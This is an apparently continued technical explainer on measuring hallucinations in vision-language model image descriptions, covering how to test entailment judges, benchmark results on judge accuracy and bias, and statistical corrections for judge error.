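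Another result from Roy and colleagues fits this explanation. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol with the method of Cho and colleagues, which uses a separate question for each fact. The average was 59.0, compared with 74.0 for whole captions. Some of this gap may come from ties, because yes-or-no answers often give two captions the same score, and a tie counts as a failure on Winoground.

It is clearer that checking claims helps than how much it helps. For GPT-5.6 Sol, about three quarters of the total gain came from Winoground, and the average gain on the other seven benchmarks was only about 1 point. Winoground depends heavily on who does what to whom, so checking claims seems to help most with descriptions that could easily confuse these roles.

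The 644 sentences lost in the Leiden result may overstate how much isolation harms visual entailment accuracy, but neither study measured this. The Leiden result measures labels for whole sentences, and under the fixed rule one wrong verdict can make a sentence's label wrong. If each verdict is independently right 90% of the time, all three verdicts for a sentence with three claims are right only 73% of the time. Visual entailment accuracy counts each claim separately, so a wrong verdict affects only one claim.

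### Which method to choose

For most tests, the best judge is a strong general vision-language model that receives the picture, the full description and the numbered list of claims, and returns one of the three verdicts for each claim. It should come from a different developer than the describer, since models tend to mark their own mistakes as correct. If the budget allows, adding a second judge from a third developer is better than running more prompts on the first.

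The prompt also needs testing. In the Leiden study, asking models to give the visible evidence before the label raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 71.6% to 74.5% when it judged claims together, but lowered InternVL3's from 75.2% to 72.3% when it judged whole sentences.

A smaller trained judge makes sense if the pictures must not leave the tester's computers, as with private letters or medical papers. The larger VisExMEM model takes about 9 seconds per picture and text, including explanations, compared with about 30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its verdicts on single claims agree less well with people's than GPT-5.6 Sol's do. Training a new classifier is worthwhile only if the tester has thousands of labelled claims from describers like the one being tested.

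If the pictures already have long human captions, comparing claims with the captions is a quick first pass. A judge with access to the picture should then check every claim the captions don't confirm. CHAIR is useful for comparison with older results and for quick checks during development.

If the judge sees the full description, an invented kitchen may make an invented kettle seem more plausible. The tester can have the judge label the gold set twice, once with the full description and once with only the claims, and keep the version that agrees more often with the human labels.

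## Where entailment judges go wrong

A judge that accepts too many claims makes every describer look more truthful than it is, and one that rejects too many has the opposite effect. Researchers have found judges of both kinds. They have also found that the same judge can do well on one describer's claims and little better than guessing on another's, so a tester has to check the judge on the kind of claims it will assess.

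### How to test a judge

The gold set should be a random sample of claims from the describer under test, because each describer makes its own kinds of mistakes. At least three people should label each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided, without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdicts. The tester then measures how well the labelers agree, settles the disputed claims and compares the judge's verdicts with the final labels.

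Because most claims are true, two people can agree on most of them even if they disagree about nearly every error. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P*ₒ is the share of labels on which people agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each label occurs. In AlignBench, Saito and colleagues' test of judges, annotators agreed on 77% of labels, but kappa was only 0.28, which means they would have agreed on about 68% by chance. On GPT-4o's sentences they agreed on 86% of labels, but kappa was only 0.22. GPT-4o made few errors, and the annotators often disagreed about where those errors were.

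The researchers settled all these conflicts themselves. They also reviewed every sentence that one trusted annotator, or any two annotators, had marked as incorrect. A majority vote would have missed an error that only one careful person noticed.

Judge accuracy can mislead for the same reason. In the 2026 edition of the test, GPT-5 hallucinated in 6.5% of its sentences, so a judge that accepted every sentence would be right 93.5% of the time. A tester should therefore report two rates, which statisticians call sensitivity and specificity:

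$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{\text{supported claims the judge accepts}}{\text{all supported claims}} \qquad \text{catch rate} = \frac{\text{unsupported claims the judge rejects}}{\text{all unsupported claims}}$$

Suppose that 65 of 1,000 claims are unsupported:

| | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Judge accuracy | Pass rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that accepts everything | 935 of 935 | 0 of 65 | 93.5% | 100% | 0% |
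| Judge that checks the picture | 860 of 935 | 52 of 65 | 91.2% | 92% | 80% |

The useless judge has the higher accuracy. The other judge is much better, but it raises many false alarms. Only 52 of the 127 claims it rejects (41%) are unsupported.

If the judge gives three verdicts, the tester should calculate the catch rate separately for contradicted and undecided claims. Atomic Visual Entailment, for example, performed far worse on undecided sentences than on the other two kinds.

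The tester also needs to hold back part of the gold set. If people try five prompts on the same claims and report the best result, some of that result is luck. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a careful way to do this, used for an entry in a contest for judges. The team used 202 English answers to make its decisions and scored the other 157 only once. It put all answers about the same picture in the same part, so the system could not benefit from having processed a picture before.

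### AUROC

Many judges give a score instead of a verdict. The tester then has to choose a cut-off before calculating a pass rate or a catch rate, and different cut-offs give different rates. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all of them at once. The curve plots the pass rate against the share of unsupported claims that the judge accepts, with one point for each possible cut-off. The area under it equals the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order:

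$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the supported claim scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs of one supported and one unsupported claim}}$$

Suppose a judge gives three supported claims scores of 95, 80 and 60, and two unsupported claims scores of 70 and 20. Pairing each supported claim with each unsupported one gives six pairs, and the supported claim scores higher in all of them except 60 against 70. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

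Unlike judge accuracy, AUROC does not reward a judge for accepting everything, because equal scores for all claims give exactly 50%. But it doesn't show where to set the cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 50 accepts all three supported claims and one unsupported claim, while 75 rejects both unsupported claims but also one supported claim. A judge with a good AUROC can still produce a poor score for the describer if the tester picks the cut-off carelessly.

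The figure also depends on how researchers handle unusable answers. Saito and colleagues gave a score of 50 to any answer their program could not read, and excluded judges that produced too many such answers.

### Why SNLI-VE accuracy is a weak guide

Many of the neutral labels in SNLI-VE are wrong, so published accuracy on that dataset is an unreliable basis for choosing a judge. Pitta and colleagues cite a measured error rate of 39% for neutral labels in the validation and test sets. About a third of the test pairs are labeled neutral, so roughly 13% of all test labels are wrong.

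About 13% of the labels in SNLI-VE are wrong, so a judge that never made a mistake would score only about 87%. OFA scored 91.2%, which was possible only because it reproduced some of the wrong labels, presumably after learning from similar errors in the training set. OFA-X, a later version that also writes explanations, scored 80.9% on e-SNLI-VE, for which people relabelled the validation and test sets by hand.

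Even with correct labels, a judge can do well on short or deliberately altered sentences and still do badly on real descriptions. The table below shows AUROC figures from Saito and colleagues. FOIL consists of captions into which a program has put one mistake, while people wrote the Winoground captions. The last two rows use sentences that describers produced.

| Test | Gemma 3 (27B) | Llama 4 (109B) | GPT-5-mini |
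|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | 91.8% | 90.3% | 94.6% |
| Winoground | 77.6% | 77.1% | 90.8% |
| AlignBench, sentences by ShareGPT | 67.6% | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| AlignBench, sentences by GPT-4o | 61.1% | 67.8% | 69.7% |

Gemma 3 scores slightly higher than Llama 4 on the two older tests but 7 to 13 points lower on real descriptions. All three judges score much higher on FOIL than on either set of real sentences.

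A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it judges entailment. In the November 2025 edition of AlignBench, models that did well on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about pictures, also tended to be good judges. In the March 2026 edition, which included more judges and describers, Saito and colleagues concluded that models that do well on MMMU are not necessarily good judges.

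### AlignBench: errors from real describers

The first edition of AlignBench had about 89,000 sentences. Six describers wrote some of them, and the rest came from prompts for two image generators. The judge saw the picture with one sentence at a time and scored each sentence from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was the best judge, with an average AUROC of 81.2%. CLIP-type models were close to 50%.

The March 2026 edition, renamed HalDec-Bench, has about 104,300 sentences and adds descriptions by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro became the best judge. GPT-5's average fell by about 3 points, mainly because the two new describers' sentences were harder to judge. The table shows five judges and five of the eight describers. An asterisk marks where a model judged its own descriptions.

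| Judge | ShareGPT | Llama 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 83.0% | 80.7% | 54.2%* | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 78.4% | 72.3% | 60.4% | 69.8%* |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5% | 73.0% | 69.7% | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| Llama 4 (109B) | 80.8% | 59.9%* | 67.8% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 63.9% | 58.2%* | 58.9% | 55.9% |

**Better describers' errors are harder to catch.** Every judge in the table does best on ShareGPT, an older describer that hallucinated in 26.6% of its sentences, and none does much better than chance on Gemini 3 Pro. Saito and colleagues suggest that a model that gets most scenes right makes subtler mistakes. The labels may also contribute, since people agreed least about GPT-4o's errors and any remaining wrong labels pull the AUROC towards 50%.

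The best judges improve over time. Judging sentences written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o itself scored 58.2%, GPT-5 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 80.7%. But describers improve too, so a judge that was good enough for last year's describer may not be good enough for this year's. A judge's average score across many describers is weak evidence of how well it judges a single strong one.

**Judges are lenient towards their own descriptions.** GPT-4o gave its own false sentences higher scores than Llama 4's. But some of the low figures with an asterisk have another explanation, because some descriptions are hard for every judge. Comparing two judges on the same sentences helps separate these effects. Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-5 by 4.6 points on Llama 4's sentences, 8.4 on GPT-4o's and 6.0 on GPT-5's, but trails it by 6.2 on Gemini 3 Pro's own. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro favours its own descriptions. The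 evidence that GPT-5 does the same is weaker, because its gap on its own sentences falls between its gaps on Llama 4's and GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o and Llama 4 both gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a description, whether the sentences were true or false. The judges had no information about a sentence's position, so they must have responded to its content or style. Opening sentences usually sum up the picture ("The image captures a serene and inviting outdoor patio area"), and the researchers suspect that such sentences are especially common in training data.

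Opening sentences contain fewer errors. Mistakes were most frequent in the second to fourth sentences, where the details begin. But a false opening sentence can mislead the reader about the whole scene, and a judge is most likely to accept errors there. A tester can check for this bias by recording which sentence each claim came from and comparing how often the judge catches false claims at each position.

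**Direction and number are weak points.** Judges gave false sentences higher scores when the error was in direction (a bird looks left in the picture but right in the description) or number (a wrong count) than when it was of another type. If the gold set contains enough direction and number errors, the tester should report the catch rate for each separately. A judge that misses most wrong counts will give a describer that often miscounts a better score than it deserves.

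AlignBench excludes sentences that people labelled "unknown", so it does not show how often judges accept claims that cannot be settled from the picture. It also tests whole sentences rather than single claims.

### AGITA-Bench: verdicts on single claims

The most recent results on single claims come from AGITA-Bench, a set of 8,735 claims that Roy and colleagues released in October 2026. Half of its 600 image-text pairs are real photographs with captions that match them well, partly or badly. The other half are generated images with the prompts used to generate them.

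People rated each claim from 0 (contradicted or unsupported) to 4 (fully supported). Seven annotators rated the same 30 pairs, which contain 460 claims, and a single person rated each of the other 570 pairs. On the shared claims, agreement between two annotators averaged a weighted kappa of 0.564. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so 4 against 3 counts as 1 and 4 against 0 counts as 16.

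For the judges, Roy and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the judge's ordering of the claims matches the people's. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders. They divided the pairs into three levels of complexity and averaged the results:

| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.701 | 0.556 | 0.683 | 0.647 |
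| VisExMEM, 9B | 0.562 | 0.330 | 0.455 | 0.449 |
| VQAScore | 0.527 | 0.323 | 0.411 | 0.420 |
| Qwen3.5-9B without special training | 0.406 | 0.308 | 0.382 | 0.365 |
| CLIPScore | 0.054 | −0.048 | −0.002 | 0.001 |

The figures 0.647 and 0.564 don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol agrees with people better than people agree with each other, because the two are different statistics calculated on different sets of claims. If a person rates four claims 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 0, 1, 2 and 3, the rank correlation is a perfect 1 because the order is the same. The weighted kappa is only 0.71, because it also counts the constant difference of one point. A fair comparison would calculate the same statistic for pairs of people and for the judge, on the same 460 claims.

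Rank correlation also depends on how varied the ratings are. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to do better on hard pairs than on medium ones, but Roy and colleagues warn against concluding that the hard pairs are easier. The generated pictures matched the hard prompts less well, which changed the spread of the ratings. The same judge could have a much lower correlation on a good describer's claims, because most of them are true and their ratings would vary little.

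The results show large differences between judges. GPT-5.6 Sol does far better than the smaller models, and CLIPScore's ratings are unrelated to people's. But GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the list of claims, which might have given it some advantage, and half the texts are prompts rather than descriptions. A tester still needs pass and catch rates for the describer being tested.

### SHROOM-Visions: finding the false words

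In the SHROOM-Visions 2026 contest, systems had to mark the exact characters that were hallucinated in answers about pictures. The contest used SHEEP, the dataset of labelled answers in four languages. Vázquez and colleagues received 623 submissions from 27 teams. One measure was overlap, the number of characters that both the system and people marked divided by the number that either marked. Overlap between pairs of SHEEP annotators was calculated the same way.

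*Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* gives the example "There are five apples and a banana" for a picture with exactly three apples. The correct marks are "five" (4 characters) and "a banana" (8 characters). A system that marks only "five apples" shares 4 characters with the correct marks. The two sets together cover 19 characters, so the overlap is 4/19, or 0.21. A system that marks "five" and "banana" gets 10/12, or 0.83.

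The best systems had an average overlap of 0.51 across the four languages, while pairs of SHEEP annotators reached 0.42 on one part of the dataset. These figures do not show that the systems did better than people, because the contest compared each system with every character that any annotator had marked, and gave full credit if neither the system nor the annotators marked anything.

Two teams, USP and L1cache, used only the text. The table compares their results with the best system in each language and with a baseline that marked nothing.

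| | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.534 |
| USP (text only) | 0.280 | 0.336 | 0.381 |
| L1cache (text only) | 0.262 | 0.291 | – |
| Marking nothing | 0.155 | 0.168 | 0.256 |

The picture helps, but a system can do surprisingly well without it. In English, USP, which used only the text, gained 0.125 over the baseline, more than a third of the best system's gain of 0.331. In French, the share was almost half. USP also scored higher in English than several systems that used the pictures. The text-only systems had probably learned which kinds of phrases tend to be wrong in these describers' answers. Such a system could seem useful in a test and then fail with a new describer, or with a false statement that sounds ordinary.

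The systems also marked too little. People found no hallucination in 15.5% to 25.5% of the answers, depending on the language, but the systems returned no marks for 30.7% to 46.0%. Finding the exact words is hard even when the judge knows there is an error. When Saito and colleagues told models that a sentence contained a mistake, the best model located it only 24.2% of the time.

Small differences in rank mean little. When Vázquez and colleagues recalculated the ranking on many random resamples of the test answers, the English winner placed between first and tenth in 95% of them. An entry that used only prompting, with no training, scored 0.410 in English, so a tester does not lose much by starting with a good general model.

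### Verdicts that don't depend on the picture

The text-only results make it unclear how much a judge that is given the picture uses it. Pitta and colleagues studied this in Llama 3.2 Vision, without further training. When they replaced the photographs with black images, the model strongly tended to invent content and base its answers on it.

Researchers also cropped the photographs at random, which often removed what the sentence was about. The model's accuracy fell from 44.5% to 34.4% with one prompt and from 41.3% to 38.0% with another. It answered "neutral" more often, as it should when evidence is missing, but still called 46% to 59% of the sentences supported. The complete photographs supported only 35%.

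Even the order of the three labels in the prompt affected the model's verdicts. The model called 57.1% of the sentences supported when "entailment" came first and 82.7% when it came last. If this model had been the judge in a test of a describer, reordering the labels alone would have changed the describer's score by more than 25 points. The model gave the same verdict across all six possible orders for only about half of the sentences.

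The model's explanations did not guarantee that its verdicts were correct or that it had used the image. For the sentence "A woman carrying a stick", one prompt produced the verdict "contradiction" along with an explanation that the image confirmed the stick. After further training, the model's explanations closely resembled human ones, but similarity scores were comparable in experiments with limited vision.

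Llama 3.2 Vision is far weaker than the best judges of 2026, but better models can also be biased toward what is typical. ProtoBias tests whether a judge chooses a correct picture over a more typical-looking one that contains an error. Roy and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 56% for animals, 51% for people and 54% for objects, close to the 50% expected by chance. CLIPScore scored 25% to 32%, so it usually chose the typical picture. The larger VisExMEM model scored 72% to 81%. A judge with this bias could easily accept "a cat with four legs" for a photograph of a three-legged cat, the same mistake that the language prior leads describers to make.

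A small study from August 2026 shows how badly a weak judge can fail. Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, built a system that answers questions about a video and names the moment that supports each claim. The test used one animated film, *Big Buck Bunny*, and 12 questions, five of them about things that never appear in it. The answers contained 40 claims, and Kumar tried several ways of checking them against the video frames:

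| Method | Claims rejected |
|---|---|
| Ask a small vision-language model whether the frame supports the claim | 0 of 40 |
| Have it describe the frame without seeing the claim, then ask a language model to compare the two strictly | 40 of 40 |
| The same, with a prompt that allows paraphrases | 0 of 40 |
| The same description, compared by a small model trained for textual entailment | 12 of 40 |

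The first method accepted even the claim that a car in the film is blue, although the film has no car, and its reasons only repeated the claim. The strict language model made the opposite error and rejected "squirrel" because the description said "squirrel character".

The entailment model was the only useful judge. It rejected 11 of the 14 claims from questions with a false premise (79%) and none of the 19 claims from ordinary factual questions. Kumar checked by hand the three false-premise claims it didn't reject and found them true. In one place the paper gives the method's rejection rate as 68%, which doesn't match its own breakdown.

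This result probably makes the method look better than it is. The same vision-language model wrote both the descriptions behind the answers and the later descriptions of the frames used to check them. If it mistook a rabbit for a cat both times, the false claim would pass. A short description also leaves out most details, so a true claim about the small print on a label would fail. The method suits a few claims about the main content of a picture better than 50 claims about its details.

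Asking directly works much better with strong models, as the AlignBench and AGITA-Bench results show. The danger is choosing a small, cheap judge and trusting its verdicts because they look reasonable. Checking the judge against even 40 labelled claims, including some false ones, would have revealed the flaws in the first three methods.

### Remedies for judge bias

**A judge from another model family** costs nothing extra, but it may not be enough. On Gemini 3 Pro's sentences, switching the judge from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5 raised the AUROC from 54.2% to 60.4%, which is still poor. The tester should compare two or three candidates on the gold set, because the best judge overall may not be the best for a particular describer.

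**Averaging several judges** reduces errors that they don't share. Saito and colleagues averaged two sizes of Llama 4, and the average beat the better of the two for every describer. On sentences written by Llama 4, however, the average reached only 65.8%, while GPT-5-mini alone reached 73.0%. Two judges from the same family are likely to share a bias, so adding a second one from the same family can't replace adding a judge from a different family.

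Asking one model several times can also help. Using ten answers from Llama 4, each with its own reasoning, raised the average AUROC by 1.3 to 3.9 points over a single answer, and most of the gain came from the first five. The team that led in three of the four languages in the SHROOM-Visions contest calls its system a committee of judges in the title of its paper, *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026). But its models also had special training, so the contest doesn't show how much the committee contributed.

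**More context or reasoning** has mixed effects. When Saito and colleagues gave the judge all the preceding sentences, GPT-5-mini gained 1.1 points on one describer and lost 0.7 and 1.6 on two others. Llama 4 lost 3.7 points on one describer, partly because it more often failed to answer in the required format. Asking for reasons before the score helped Llama 4 by up to 3.6 points, but its effect on GPT-4.1-mini ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 4.5. Claims depend more on context than whole sentences do, so the full description may be more useful for judging claims.

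**Cropped evidence** directs the judge to the relevant part of the picture, but it should come with the full picture, as in VisExMEM. Roy and colleagues also tested whether training a judge to depend on the right region helps. The larger model averaged 73.4 on five benchmarks when its last training stage combined correct verdicts with dependence on the evidence, compared with 70.4 when it was trained only for correct verdicts. Later adding a reward for using the evidence raised the lower score only to 70.5, so the benefit depends on how the training combines the two goals. For a commercial judge, the tester can supply enlarged regions next to the full picture and check whether the catch rate improves, especially for small text and counts.

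Blank-image controls test whether the judge uses the picture at all by running the same claims again with black images. A good judge should label nearly all of them undecided, and any it still labels supported show the influence of the language prior. A strong model may detect the black image and label fewer claims supported than it normally would, so a second check with a photograph that belongs to another description is useful. Some general claims, such as "there is a person", will then be true by chance, but a specific claim about a blue mug next to a box of ibuprofen should fail.

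Changing the order of the labels is another easy check. If the share of accepted claims changes by more than a percentage point or two, the tester should average the results over several orders or choose another judge. These controls can expose a judge whose answers don't depend on the picture, but a judge that passes them all can still get the picture's contents wrong.

**Human review of a sample** is the only remedy here that measures the remaining errors directly. The sample has to include claims that the judge accepted. Suppose the judge accepts 1,900 of 2,000 claims and rejects 100. People review all 100 rejected claims and find that 60 are really unsupported. They also review 300 random accepted claims and find 6 unsupported ones, or 2%. That suggests about 38 missed errors among the 1,900 accepted claims:

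$$\text{estimated catch rate} = \frac{60}{60 + 38} \approx 61\%$$

Reviewing only the rejected claims would have revealed the 40 false alarms but not the missed errors. The estimate of missed errors is rough because it depends on just 6 claims. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 82, which puts the catch rate between 42% and 81%.

A judge's catch rate is harder to measure on strong describers because their errors are rare. With about 100 unsupported claims, a measured catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If 6.5% of claims are unsupported, people would have to label about 1,500 random claims to find 100. Testers who can't label so many can instead label a larger share of the claims on which two judges disagree. They still need a random sample of the rest to find errors that both judges miss, and they need to weight the results to correct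 for the uneven sampling.

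## Turning verdicts into a score

Suppose the photograph behind the mug description shows a box of paracetamol 500 mg, not ibuprofen, and no spoon. Of the ten claims on the list, the photograph supports seven: the two mugs, their colours and positions, the counter, the medicine box and the dose. It contradicts the drug name and the spoon, and leaves undecided whether it is morning.

With seven of ten claims supported, the description's visual entailment accuracy is 0.70. Other rules give other scores for the same verdicts:

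| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided claims count against the describer | 7/10 | 0.70 |
| Undecided claims are left out | 7/9 | 0.78 |
| Only contradicted claims count against it | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| Share of sentences that are fully supported | 0/3 | 0 |

The last score is zero because each of the three sentences contains one unsupported claim. Some tests instead check whether the whole description is free of errors, as CHAIR*s* does for invented objects. CHAIR*s* would count the spoon as an error but not the drug name, because the medicine box exists.

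The wrong drug name lowers the describer's score by a tenth, the same as the missing spoon, even though it could lead a reader to take the wrong tablets. Weighting the errors can correct this, but a tester first needs a reliable unweighted score.

### Averaging by claim or by picture

A test has many pictures, and there are two ways to combine them. If picture *i* has *n*ᵢ claims, of which *k*ᵢ are supported, and there are *N* pictures, then

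$$\text{score by claim} = \frac{\sum_i k_i}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad \text{score by picture} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

Suppose one description has 40 claims, 32 of them supported, and another has 5, all supported. Scoring by claim pools all the claims and gives 37/45, or 82%. Scoring by picture averages the two descriptions' scores, 80% and 100%, and gives 90%. The score by claim estimates how often a claim is true, but long descriptions dominate it. The score by picture shows how accurate a typical description is.

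How scores are averaged can change a ranking. In *CapProbe*, a test of detailed captions, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much correct information captions contain for their length. When every picture counted equally, GPT-4o led GPT-5.5 by 2.55 to 2.53. When pictures with longer captions and more questions counted more, GPT-5.5 led by 2.08 to 1.91. The score by claim follows the definition of visual entailment accuracy and is the better main result, but the tester should also give the score by picture if descriptions vary a lot in length.

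### Margins of error

Because claims about the same picture are not independent, the margin of error has to allow for the grouping. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error for test items that come in groups. For claims grouped by picture, with *n* claims in total and a score by claim of *p*, it is almost exactly

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i (k_i - n_i p)^2}$$

Suppose a model describes 100 pictures, making ten claims about each. In 75 descriptions all ten claims are true, and in the other 25 only six are, so the score is 90%. Each of the 75 has one more true claim than the average of nine, and each of the 25 has three fewer. The sum under the square root is therefore 75 × 1 + 25 × 9 = 300, and the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 86.6% to 93.4%. Treating the 1,000 claims as independent would give 88.1% to 91.9%.

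The effect of grouping varies by test. Miller found a standard error three times the naive one on one set of reading questions, many of which shared a passage, but only 10% larger than the naive one on another.

Resampling whole pictures, a method called the cluster bootstrap, gives a similar interval without a formula. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) applies it to questions about charts, and it works the same way for claims about photographs:

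1. Draw as many pictures as the test has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the claims for each drawn picture and compute the score.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The same procedure works for every score in this section, including weighted ones, but it can't make up for too few pictures. *Position* (2025) advises against the usual normal-curve intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and 1,500 claims about 30 pictures are closer to 30 data points than to 1,500.

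When two describers have described the same pictures, the tester should compare their scores picture by picture. Some pictures are hard for both, and subtracting one score from the other on each picture removes that shared difficulty. If the two describers' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. The claims can't be paired because the describers make different ones, so each bootstrap draw uses both describers' claims about the same pictures.

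### Why long descriptions are riskier

Most long descriptions can contain an error even when the score per claim is high. If each claim in a 15-claim description independently has a 95% chance of being true, all 15 are true only 46% of the time. For 95% of such descriptions to be free of errors, each claim would need a 99.7% chance of being true.

Real errors are not independent. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), removing invented objects from the second sentence of a caption made them much less likely in later sentences. Errors also recur across different answers about the same picture. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave three older models five different prompts per picture. On average, about 70% of the invented objects appeared in more than one of the five answers.

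When errors cluster like this, more descriptions contain none. In the example with 100 pictures, 75% of the descriptions were error-free, but only 35% would have been if errors had occurred independently at the same rate. The tester should therefore count the error-free descriptions instead of calculating their share from the score per claim.

A score from short descriptions also can't be applied to long ones, because invented objects become more frequent towards the end of a description. Zheng and colleagues argue that this happens because the model runs out of objects it can recognise and fills the rest of its answer with likely ones, not because of length itself. When they cropped the pictures to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description into the prompt, invented objects appeared earlier. If they are right, asking for 15 claims about a nearly empty room is more likely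 to produce invented objects than asking for 15 about a busy kitchen.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

The share of claims that a judge accepts is not the share that are true. Let *t* be the true share of supported claims, *s* the judge's pass rate and *c* its catch rate, both measured on the gold set. The judge accepts a share *s* of the supported claims and, by mistake, a share 1 − *c* of the others. The observed score *o* is therefore

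$$o = ts + (1-t)(1-c) = t(s+c-1) + 1 - c$$

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

$$t = \frac{o + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that judge other models. With *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.70, an observed value of 0.885 becomes (0.885 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.585/0.65 = 0.90.

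The next table shows what the same judge would report for describers of different quality.

| True share of supported claims | Observed share | Rejected claims that really are unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.820 | 78% |
| 0.90 | 0.885 | 61% |
| 0.95 | 0.9175 | 42% |
| 0.98 | 0.937 | 22% |

The judge's errors raise scores whose true value is below (1 − *c*)/(2 − *s* − *c*), here 0.857, and lower those above it, so the weakest describer looks better than it is and the others look worse. The errors also reduce the true gap between 0.90 and 0.95 from 5 points to 3.25.

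The last column matters to anyone who wants to publish or repair individual errors. Of 1,000 claims by the best describer, 20 are unsupported. The judge rejects 14 of these and 49 of the 980 supported claims, so only 14 of its 63 rejections (22%) are real errors. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which rejections are real errors.

False rejections distort the count of error-free descriptions even more. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims and its mistakes are independent, it will accept all the claims in an error-free 15-claim description only 46% of the time. People therefore have to count the error-free descriptions themselves, on a sample.

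### The margin after correction

A corrected score has a wider margin than a raw one, because *s* and *c* are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines the sources of uncertainty. For *n* judged claims and a gold set with *m*₁ supported and *m*₀ unsupported claims, the standard error is

$$SE(t) = \frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{o(1-o)}{n} + \frac{(1-t)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0} + \frac{t^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

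The correction includes small adjustments for small samples. With 2,000 judged claims and a gold set of 900 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the corrected score in the example is 90.0%, plus or minus 3.2 points. The raw score is 88.5%, plus or minus 1.4 points, which just excludes the true value. Both margins are calculated as if the claims were independent. To account for claims that come from the same picture, the tester can resample the test pictures and the gold-set pictures separately and repeat the calculation each time.

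If the 1,000 gold claims are a random sample of the describer's claims, people's labels alone give 90% plus or minus 1.9 points, which is more precise than the corrected score. Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be to improve on people's labels alone, even if it can give unlimited verdicts. For a true score of 90% and a judge whose *s* and *c* are equal, both must exceed about 93%. None of the seven judges they tested on a benchmark of chatbot answers was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

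Combining the two kinds of evidence is better than choosing between them. A method called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human score on gold set} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's score on the other claims} - \text{judge's score on gold set})$$

The factor *λ* depends on how good the judge is, and is about 0.57 in this example. Suppose people mark 89% of the gold claims as supported, and the judge accepts 87.5% of the gold claims and 88.5% of the rest. The estimate is then 0.89 + 0.57 × 0.01, or 89.6%. With a very large number of extra verdicts, the margin would shrink from 1.9 points to about 1.5.

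The Rogan-Gladen formula is the right choice when the gold set contains a different proportion of errors from the test, for example because the tester added false claims to measure *c* more precisely. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it stayed accurate when the proportions differed, while the alternatives, including the method that PPI++ builds on, did not.

### When the correction fails

The correction divides by *s* + *c* − 1, which is zero for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes that case, but values close to zero also magnify errors in the observed score. A one-point error becomes 1.5 points in the corrected score if the denominator is 0.65, and 10 points if it is 0.10. The denominator can easily be that small for judges that do little better than chance on the strongest describers' sentences.

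A corrected score above 1 is a warning sign. With *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.70, for example, an observed score of 0.96 becomes a corrected score of 1.015. The tester can cap the score at 1, but should also check whether the gold set resembles the test.

The formula also assumes that *s* and *c* are the same in the gold set and in the test, but they may differ between describers. Suppose 95% of describer A's claims and 94% of describer B's are true, but B makes subtler errors, of which the judge catches only 40%. The judge accepts 91.75% of A's claims and 92.9% of B's. If the tester corrects both with values measured on A, A gets 95% and B gets 96.8%, so the less accurate describer scores higher. Using B's own catch rate gives B the correct score of 94%.

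*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models on written exam questions. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (*s* + *c* − 1 was 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38).

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
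| Correction with shared *s* and *c* | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate *s* and *c* | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate gold sets | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

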